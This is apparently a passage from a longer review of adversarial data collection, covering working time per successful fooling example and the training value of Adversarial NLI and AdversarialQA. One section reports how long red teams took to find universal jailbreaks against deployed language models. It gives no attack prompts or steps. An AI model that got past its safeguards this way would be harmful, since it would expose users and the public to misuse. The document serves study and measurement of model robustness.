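Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured working time directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The target was a classifier that predicted whether the last sentence of a short story excerpt introduced an injury. Contractors edited excerpts until the classifier missed an injury, and other people then checked that the text really described one.

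The researchers compared four classifiers. They trained the first on ordinary story excerpts. For the other three, they added one type of data at a time, starting with examples that contractors had written by hand, then software paraphrases of these, then examples from contractors who used an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. All four trained on the same number of excerpts, so the later ones did not benefit from a larger dataset.

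In the main test, every contractor used the tool and worked against a randomly chosen classifier each day, without knowing which one. Contractors clocked in and out during the 14-day test, and the researchers divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes. The result therefore includes time spent on failed attempts, unlike the averages published for Adversarial NLI. The table shows the first and last classifiers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

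| | Ordinary training only | All adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 min (12–14) | 26 min (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 min (16–24) | 44 min (31–67) |

The times without the tool come from a smaller experiment, and the paper describes random assignment only for the main test. Without the tool, the time increased by an estimated factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Both comparisons are consistent with a doubling, and the one with the tool is precise enough to rule out a small effect.

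The table also shows that a change of tools could easily distort a comparison between studies. Between the first classifier without the tool and the last one with it, the time rises from 20 to 26 minutes, an increase of only 30%.

The examples that fooled later classifiers were also less severe. One researcher rated ten examples per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (the most severe and explicit injury), without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The average was somewhat lower for the classifiers with more adversarial training. The worst example that fooled the first classifier made clear that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the last only implied that someone's father had died earlier. With one rater and 40 examples, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the cost of finding an equally severe failure more than doubled.

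Borderline examples also make validation harder. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial excerpts but only 0.39% of the ordinary ones, and each disagreement required another judgement.

The doubling did not show up on ordinary text. In a test of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the first and last classifiers each missed two injuries. Failures this rare are almost impossible to compare by random sampling, even with at least two labels per excerpt. The contractors' working times clearly separated the two classifiers, which is a strong practical reason to measure them. But these times measure how well a classifier resists people trying to fool it, which can improve without any visible change in how often it fails in normal use.

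A classifier can also become expensive to fool by rejecting nearly everything. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this by setting each threshold so that filtering did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. At those thresholds, all four classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. If a study does not check for false rejections, a higher cost may only reflect a more cautious model.

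### Hours per success against deployed language models

For publicly released language models, the closest comparable numbers come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model give answers it should refuse. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 measured how many prompts per person-hour produced a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several cycles of attack and retraining. That works out to an increase in working time per violation from 33 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes.

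More recent figures usually measure the time to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time to find on the newer one. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

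The 40-fold increase is far larger than any in the earlier studies, but it applies to one pair of models and one kind of request. According to Davies, biological misuse requests took about 5 hours on a single model, while other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. The kind of request can therefore change the time needed by a factor of 30, nearly as much as the change of model did.

The precision of the 40-fold figure is also unclear. If each of the two times comes from a single search that ended at its first success, and successes occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the ratio of the true average times runs from about 1.1 to more than 1,600. The constant rate is a crude assumption because experts learn as they search, but one success per model can show little more than that the newer model was harder to break.

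These hours do not convert directly into a cost per validated fooling example. An Adversarial NLI writer starts again with each new passage, and each success takes roughly as much work as the last. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so once it is found, further harmful answers cost very little. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 7 hours of work costs $700, but if the attacker then obtains thousands of harmful answers, the average cost per answer could be a few cents.

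Davies reports only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to effort and investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers that screen conversations. The cost of breaking a deployed system can therefore rise even when its underlying language model stays the same.

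According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. This is close to the 7 hours in the earlier comparison, but it is for a different kind of harm, so it isn't part of the same series.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) found no universal jailbreak in the newest Claude and GPT models at the time, or in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It used a systematic search rather than timed human work, so its results don't give hours per success. A single cost figure per model can also mislead, because results can differ by domain. The search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

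A search that finds no validated fooling example gives only a lower bound on the cost per example. If successes occur randomly at a constant average rate, the average time per success is, with 95% confidence, more than a third of the time spent searching. Thirty hours without a success would therefore show only that a success takes more than about 10 hours on average. As models improve, evaluators will need longer searches to set even a useful lower bound.

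### Other causes of a higher price

Tools can change the time needed per validated fooling example by more than a generation of training does. In the ELECTRA study, Bartolo and colleagues gave some writers an assistant program that suggested questions, starting with those the target model seemed most likely to get wrong. These writers were doing ordinary annotation and were not trying to fool the model, yet they produced a validated fooling example for every 1,760 seconds of work. Unaided writers who were trying to fool the same model needed 4,863 seconds. If the model became twice as hard to fool, writers with the assistant would still be faster than unaided writers were against the original model.

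The choice of writers can also hide improvement in the target models. The claimed fooling rate in *Humanity's Last Exam* was no lower than in Adversarial NLI, because academic experts had replaced crowdworkers.

Even with the same people, tools and pay, the measured cost per example reflects what those people can do. Contractors working against Redwood's most robust classifier tended to submit borderline injuries. When Ziegler and colleagues used the editing tool themselves, they produced more explicit injuries, partly because they searched differently. A data buyer can reasonably base a budget on the contractors' 26 minutes per example, since the buyer will hire similar people. That figure is a weaker measure of security, because an attacker with a better approach may need much less time.

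## Whether the examples repay their cost

In *Dynabench*, Kiela and colleagues defend the higher price of adversarial examples as a "research bet" that each one is worth more to researchers. They add that adversarial datasets may stay useful as benchmarks for longer, in which case the higher price "could turn out to be a bargain".

At the quoted prices, an adversarial example costs $1.00 and an ordinary one $0.50 to $0.64, so the adversarial example has to be worth 1.6 to 2 times as much to repay its cost. It could be worth that much in a benchmark but not as training data, or the reverse. Kiela and colleagues call having a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation but less clearly useful for training.

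### Training on equal numbers of examples

Nie and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data using the same number of examples. They trained one RoBERTa model on the roughly 943,000 examples in SNLI and MultiNLI, and another on the same data with about 163,000 examples replaced by the Adversarial NLI training set. The table gives both models' accuracy on development sets.

| Development set | Ordinary data only | With adversarial data |
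|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 48.0% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| SNLI | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| MultiNLI | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial data also helps on the ordinary sets, but a gain of 0.1 points on about 10,000 SNLI examples is only about ten more correct answers. It is safer to say that adversarial data replaced a sixth of the ordinary data without any loss.

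The gains on the adversarial sets are large, but some of them may come from models learning the writers' habits. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model on the writers' sentences without the passages needed to judge them. It still scored 46.3% on the second round's test set and 42.8% on the third's, where guessing would have scored 33%. A model that also had the passages scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher, compared with 24 points higher in the first round. Nie and colleagues see the small differences in the later rounds as a sign of how hard those rounds were for models of the time.

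Tests written by other researchers give better evidence of a real gain. Adding Adversarial NLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6%, which fits the fact that writers often fooled the models with numbers and dates. Accuracy on antonyms rose by four to five points, and scores on negation, word overlap and spelling errors barely changed. However, the adversarial data was added to the ordinary data, so the improved model also trained on more examples.

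Nie and colleagues also compared validated fooling examples with an equal number of unvalidated sentences, most of which had failed to fool the model. The validated examples were much more useful for training, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unvalidated ones did no better than guessing. This seems to justify paying for successes. But they probably measured accuracy on Adversarial NLI's own development sets, which would have favoured the validated examples because every sentence in those sets had also fooled a target model.

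### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues tested the training value of adversarial questions more directly. They randomly assigned writers to fool a BERT model, to fool an ELECTRA model, or to write questions with no model to fool. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay. The two adversarial groups were also offered the bonus described earlier. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions.

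The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for each target model. If writers had fooled the model with two of their five questions about a passage, the first set included those two, the second included two drawn at random from the five, and the third included two ordinary questions about the same passage. The sets for BERT had about 11,300 questions each, and the sets for ELECTRA had about 14,600 each.

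The table shows how well a RoBERTa model did after training on each BERT set. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over ten training runs.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
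| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training data helped on AdversarialQA and on DROP, whose creators had also used a target model, but it did worse than ordinary data on most other datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on the three sets, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than ten points on six. But even on AdversarialQA, an ELECTRA model trained on questions written to fool ELECTRA did no better than one trained on ordinary questions.

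This is probably because writers avoid questions the target model answers well. Among the development questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who", compared with 148 and 220 among the same number of ordinary questions. A model trained on the adversarial set therefore sees fewer questions about dates and people, which are common in ordinary tests.

In the middle column, randomly drawn adversarial questions usually trained better models than questions that had fooled BERT, which is a problem for anyone who pays per fooling example. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that trying to fool the model may matter more than succeeding. Label quality could explain why this appears to contradict Nie and colleagues' result. Nie and colleagues compared checked successes with unchecked sentences. Kaushik and colleagues had validators check only about a fifth of the questions, and selecting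 apparent successes concentrates the writers' mistakes. In the earlier invented example of a model that errs on 20% of inputs, about 26% of claimed successes are faulty, compared with 8% of a random draw.

The study cost about $50,000, including pilots, and took seven months. Its datasets include about 31,000 questions that fooled a model. If the two adversarial groups accounted for two-thirds of the spending, each of these questions cost a little over $1, without full validation.

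### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace and colleagues suspected that adversarial data had done poorly on ordinary tests because researchers had stopped collecting it too soon. They tested this in a 20-round NLI experiment that compared data collected with an updated target model, a fixed one, and none.

They needed a test that did not favour the adversarial groups, so they and five other NLI researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages without using a model. They removed 21 sentences that too many crowdworkers labelled differently. People labelled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

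Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but its advantage disappeared as accuracy levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated-target group reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy works out at about 79%. It did so with about 10% fewer training sentences after validation. The model trained on data collected against the fixed model had an accuracy between the two.

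Wallace and colleagues attribute the late gain to variety. The sentences written to fool the updated model contained more distinct word pairs and resembled each other less, and fewer of their labels could be guessed from the wording alone. A small set of varied, difficult sentences may be hard to learn from, while a large set covers more of the task.

The advantage was smaller for a model that writers had not faced. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different language model, it scored 85.8% with the updated-target data and 83.1% with ordinary data, a 16% reduction in errors. On two tests about other texts, all three collections gave similar results. Wallace and colleagues' answer to Kaushik and colleagues therefore holds for new, non-adversarial sentences about familiar passages, but it does not establish whether adversarial data helps on unfamiliar material.

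### When the cheapest fooling example is a poor buy

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues did find a gain on unfamiliar material. They trained ELECTRA models on 2,000 validated questions from each of 20 collection methods, including the unaided ordinary and adversarial writing compared earlier. Adversarial writing gave a slightly lower F1 score than ordinary writing on SQuAD (85.0 versus 85.7), but a higher one on MRQA, a group of question-answering datasets from other sources (58.8 versus 52.0).

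Kaushik and colleagues also took their outside datasets from MRQA, and on those, training on ordinary questions mostly worked better than training on adversarial ones. The studies differ in several ways that could matter. Bartolo and colleagues used a stronger target model, a much smaller training set and three validators for every question. They also trained on all valid questions, including those that had not fooled the model. At a vMER of 1.86%, only about 37 of the 2,000 adversarial questions had fooled it. Those 37 seem unlikely to have produced the whole gain, so most of it probably came from the other 98%, which writers had composed while trying to fool the model.

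Results from the assisted settings are another reason not to judge a collection by its fooling examples. The next table compares five of the 20 settings. "Likeliest first" means the assistant program offered the questions it rated most probable, and "hardest first" means it began with the questions on which the target model did worst.

| How writers worked | Seconds per validated fooling example | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, aimed at RoBERTa | MRQA |
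|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaided | 11,537 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial, unaided | 4,863 | 85.0 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, assistant trained on SQuAD, likeliest first | 3,501 | 86.5 | 24.1 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial, assistant trained on AdversarialQA, suggested answers, likeliest first | 988 | 83.8 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| The same, hardest first | 668 | 83.9 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The fooling examples in the bottom row took the least working time in the study, about a seventh of that for unaided adversarial writing. The resulting model was better on the hardest AdversarialQA questions but 3.6 points worse on MRQA. Unaided adversarial writing took the most time per fooling example of any adversarial setting, yet its data produced the best model on MRQA. With only 2,000 questions per setting, small differences between rows could be chance, but anyone who chose the setting with the least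 time per fooling example would clearly have chosen the wrong data for general use.

### Equal size and equal budget

All these experiments compare roughly equal numbers of examples. A fixed budget buys fewer adversarial examples than ordinary ones, so an equal-size comparison overstates their value for money. If adversarial examples cost twice as much, they are the better purchase only if a set of them reduces errors more than an ordinary set twice the size.

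Kaushik and colleagues trained models on 11,300 and on 23,100 ordinary questions and tested them on questions from the same source. With the larger set, BERT made 21% fewer errors, RoBERTa 10% fewer and ELECTRA 9% fewer.

Suppose that a given number of ordinary examples leaves a model making 100 errors on a test, and the same number of adversarial examples leaves it making 74, as in the final round of Wallace and colleagues' study. If adversarial examples cost twice as much, the same money buys twice as many ordinary ones, which would leave between 79 and 91 errors at the rates above. Adversarial data still wins, but its advantage shrinks from 26% to somewhere between 6% and 19%. If it cost four times as much, the money would double the ordinary data twice and leave 62 to 84 errors, so ordinary data could come out ahead. (These are calculations, and the effect of doubling comes from a different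 task.)

Wallace and colleagues estimate that their adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, and conclude that it is better to buy a few adversarial examples than many ordinary ones. They base this on learning curves from equal-size collections and did not run an experiment at a fixed budget. They ran 20 rounds of each kind, but 40 ordinary rounds would have cost about as much as 20 adversarial ones. Accuracy with ordinary data had already levelled off, so another 20 rounds would probably not have closed the gap.

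At the same prices, ordinary data is the better purchase when the budget is small. Four adversarial rounds cost as much as eight ordinary ones, and ordinary data gave better results even when both had four rounds. Unless extra ordinary data does harm, ordinary data would have been the better purchase for any budget up to at least the cost of eight ordinary rounds, or 4,400 sentences.

The extra writing time matters much less in *Models in the Loop*. An adversarial question took an estimated 24% longer to write, so the time spent on 2,000 of them would have produced about 2,480 ordinary questions. Another 480 ordinary questions would probably not have raised the MRQA score by 6.8 points. A small adversarial set was therefore the better use of writing time here, unlike in the early rounds of Wallace and colleagues. One possible reason is that Wallace and colleagues' model had already trained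 on several large NLI datasets, whereas Bartolo and colleagues' models had only the 2,000 questions to learn the task from.

### What the failed attempts are worth

The cost per validated fooling example assigns all spending to the successes, which is fair only if the failed attempts are worthless. Nie and colleagues kept the failed attempts as training data in Adversarial NLI. Of the dataset's roughly 16,100 validated fooling examples, 6,400 went into the development and test sets, leaving about 9,700 in a training set of 162,865, or 6%. The other 94% had failed to fool the model or had lost their original label in validation.

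A model clearly learned something from these sentences. A RoBERTa model trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, compared with 90.8% for one trained on nearly six times as many ordinary examples. Nie and colleagues prefer to compare the 86.3% with the similar score of a BERT model trained on all the ordinary data, but those scores are similar largely because RoBERTa is the better model.

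Each validated fooling example in Adversarial NLI came with about 9.5 other sentences. Repeating the work at $15 an hour would cost roughly $3 per validated example, as estimated earlier, but a buyer who wants training data can subtract the value of the other sentences from that price.

| Assumed value of each other sentence | Net cost per validated fooling example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 |
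| $0.10 | $2.05 |
| $0.30, the low end of pay for an ordinary NLI sentence | $0.15 |

In the bottom row, the fooling examples are almost a free by-product of ordinary data collection. This probably overvalues the sentences that failed to fool the model, because nobody checked most of them and many are similar attempts at the same passage. Their value also depends on the buyer's aim. They were nearly useless for correcting the errors that Adversarial NLI tests, but Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that unsuccessful adversarial questions can be at least as useful as successful ones for general training. A buyer who wants only a benchmark cannot use them at all, so each fooling example costs that buyer the full $3.

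### How long the benchmarks have lasted

Early language models' low scores exaggerate how difficult Adversarial NLI remained as models improved, because these models saw at most a few worked examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the smaller versions of the model scored at chance, while the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best published result on the third round. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters reached only 39.7% on the second round. RoBERTa had scored 48.9% on that round in 2019 after training on the dataset.

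By late 2024, the largest models tested in *Lost in Inference* (2024), which included Llama 3.1 405B, did not exceed 70% on Adversarial NLI. They did much better on the other NLI benchmarks, so those benchmarks had little left to measure. The study examined 40 of Llama's apparent errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. This problem is less common in Adversarial NLI, where the expert reviewer mentioned earlier flagged only 3–4% of the development sentences.

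Researchers were still using both adversarial benchmarks in 2026. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B got the best scores when its prompt included worked examples, with an F1 of 66.8 (averaged over the three labels) on the third round of Adversarial NLI and 68.5 on AdversarialQA. Without the examples, it scored 60.0 and 55.6. These scores do not show how hard either benchmark still is for the leading models of 2026, because models of this size are well behind them.

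The AdversarialQA score may also reflect the marking as much as the questions. The ELECTRA model that writers tried to fool in *Models in the Loop* had already averaged 70.8 across the three parts of AdversarialQA in 2021, after training on similar questions. A prompted model may lose points under F1 for a correct answer worded slightly differently from the reference. People also often disagree with the writer about the exact words, so no one can expect a perfect score. Such disagreement could account for most of the remaining gap.

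The evidence that the test remains useful is firmer for Adversarial NLI. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, compared a small language model that read ordinary text with one that read only a list of simple facts extracted from it. The second model was 1.9 points less accurate on SNLI but 9 to 14 points less accurate on Adversarial NLI. A researcher using only SNLI would have concluded that the extraction barely reduced accuracy.

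Adversarial NLI did stay useful for longer, as hoped, at least until 2024 for the largest models and into 2026 for small ones. MultiNLI came out in 2018, and RoBERTa exceeded 90% on it a year later. The extra cost was also small. If each of the 6,400 development and test sentences cost between $1.00 and $1.95, the two plausible estimates from earlier, the total was between about $2,300 and $9,300 more than it would have been at SNLI or MultiNLI prices. Adversarial collection may not be the only reason the benchmark lasted longer, because its passages were also longer and harder than SNLI's captions.

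A test aimed at one family of models can also produce a misleading ranking. On the third round, the RoBERTa models it targeted scored 20.4%, while a BERT model trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4%, even though RoBERTa did better on both ordinary benchmarks. This bias presumably matters less for later models that have little in common with RoBERTa.

Researchers have also long used Adversarial NLI as training data, though there is less evidence that it offers an advantage. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses NLI classifiers to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in text meant for a language model. It reports that two classifiers trained partly on Adversarial NLI performed similarly to one trained on MultiNLI.

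Language models now also offer a cheaper alternative to paid writers. In *VAULT* (2025), one language model writes adversarial NLI sentences, and three others must agree on the label before a sentence enters the training set. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) describes a system that learns which kinds of generated sentence expose a classifier's weaknesses. Training on those sentences raised a small RoBERTa model's accuracy on Adversarial NLI by 2.83 points more than training on machine-written paraphrases did. Both evaluations use sentences that people were paid to write in 2019.
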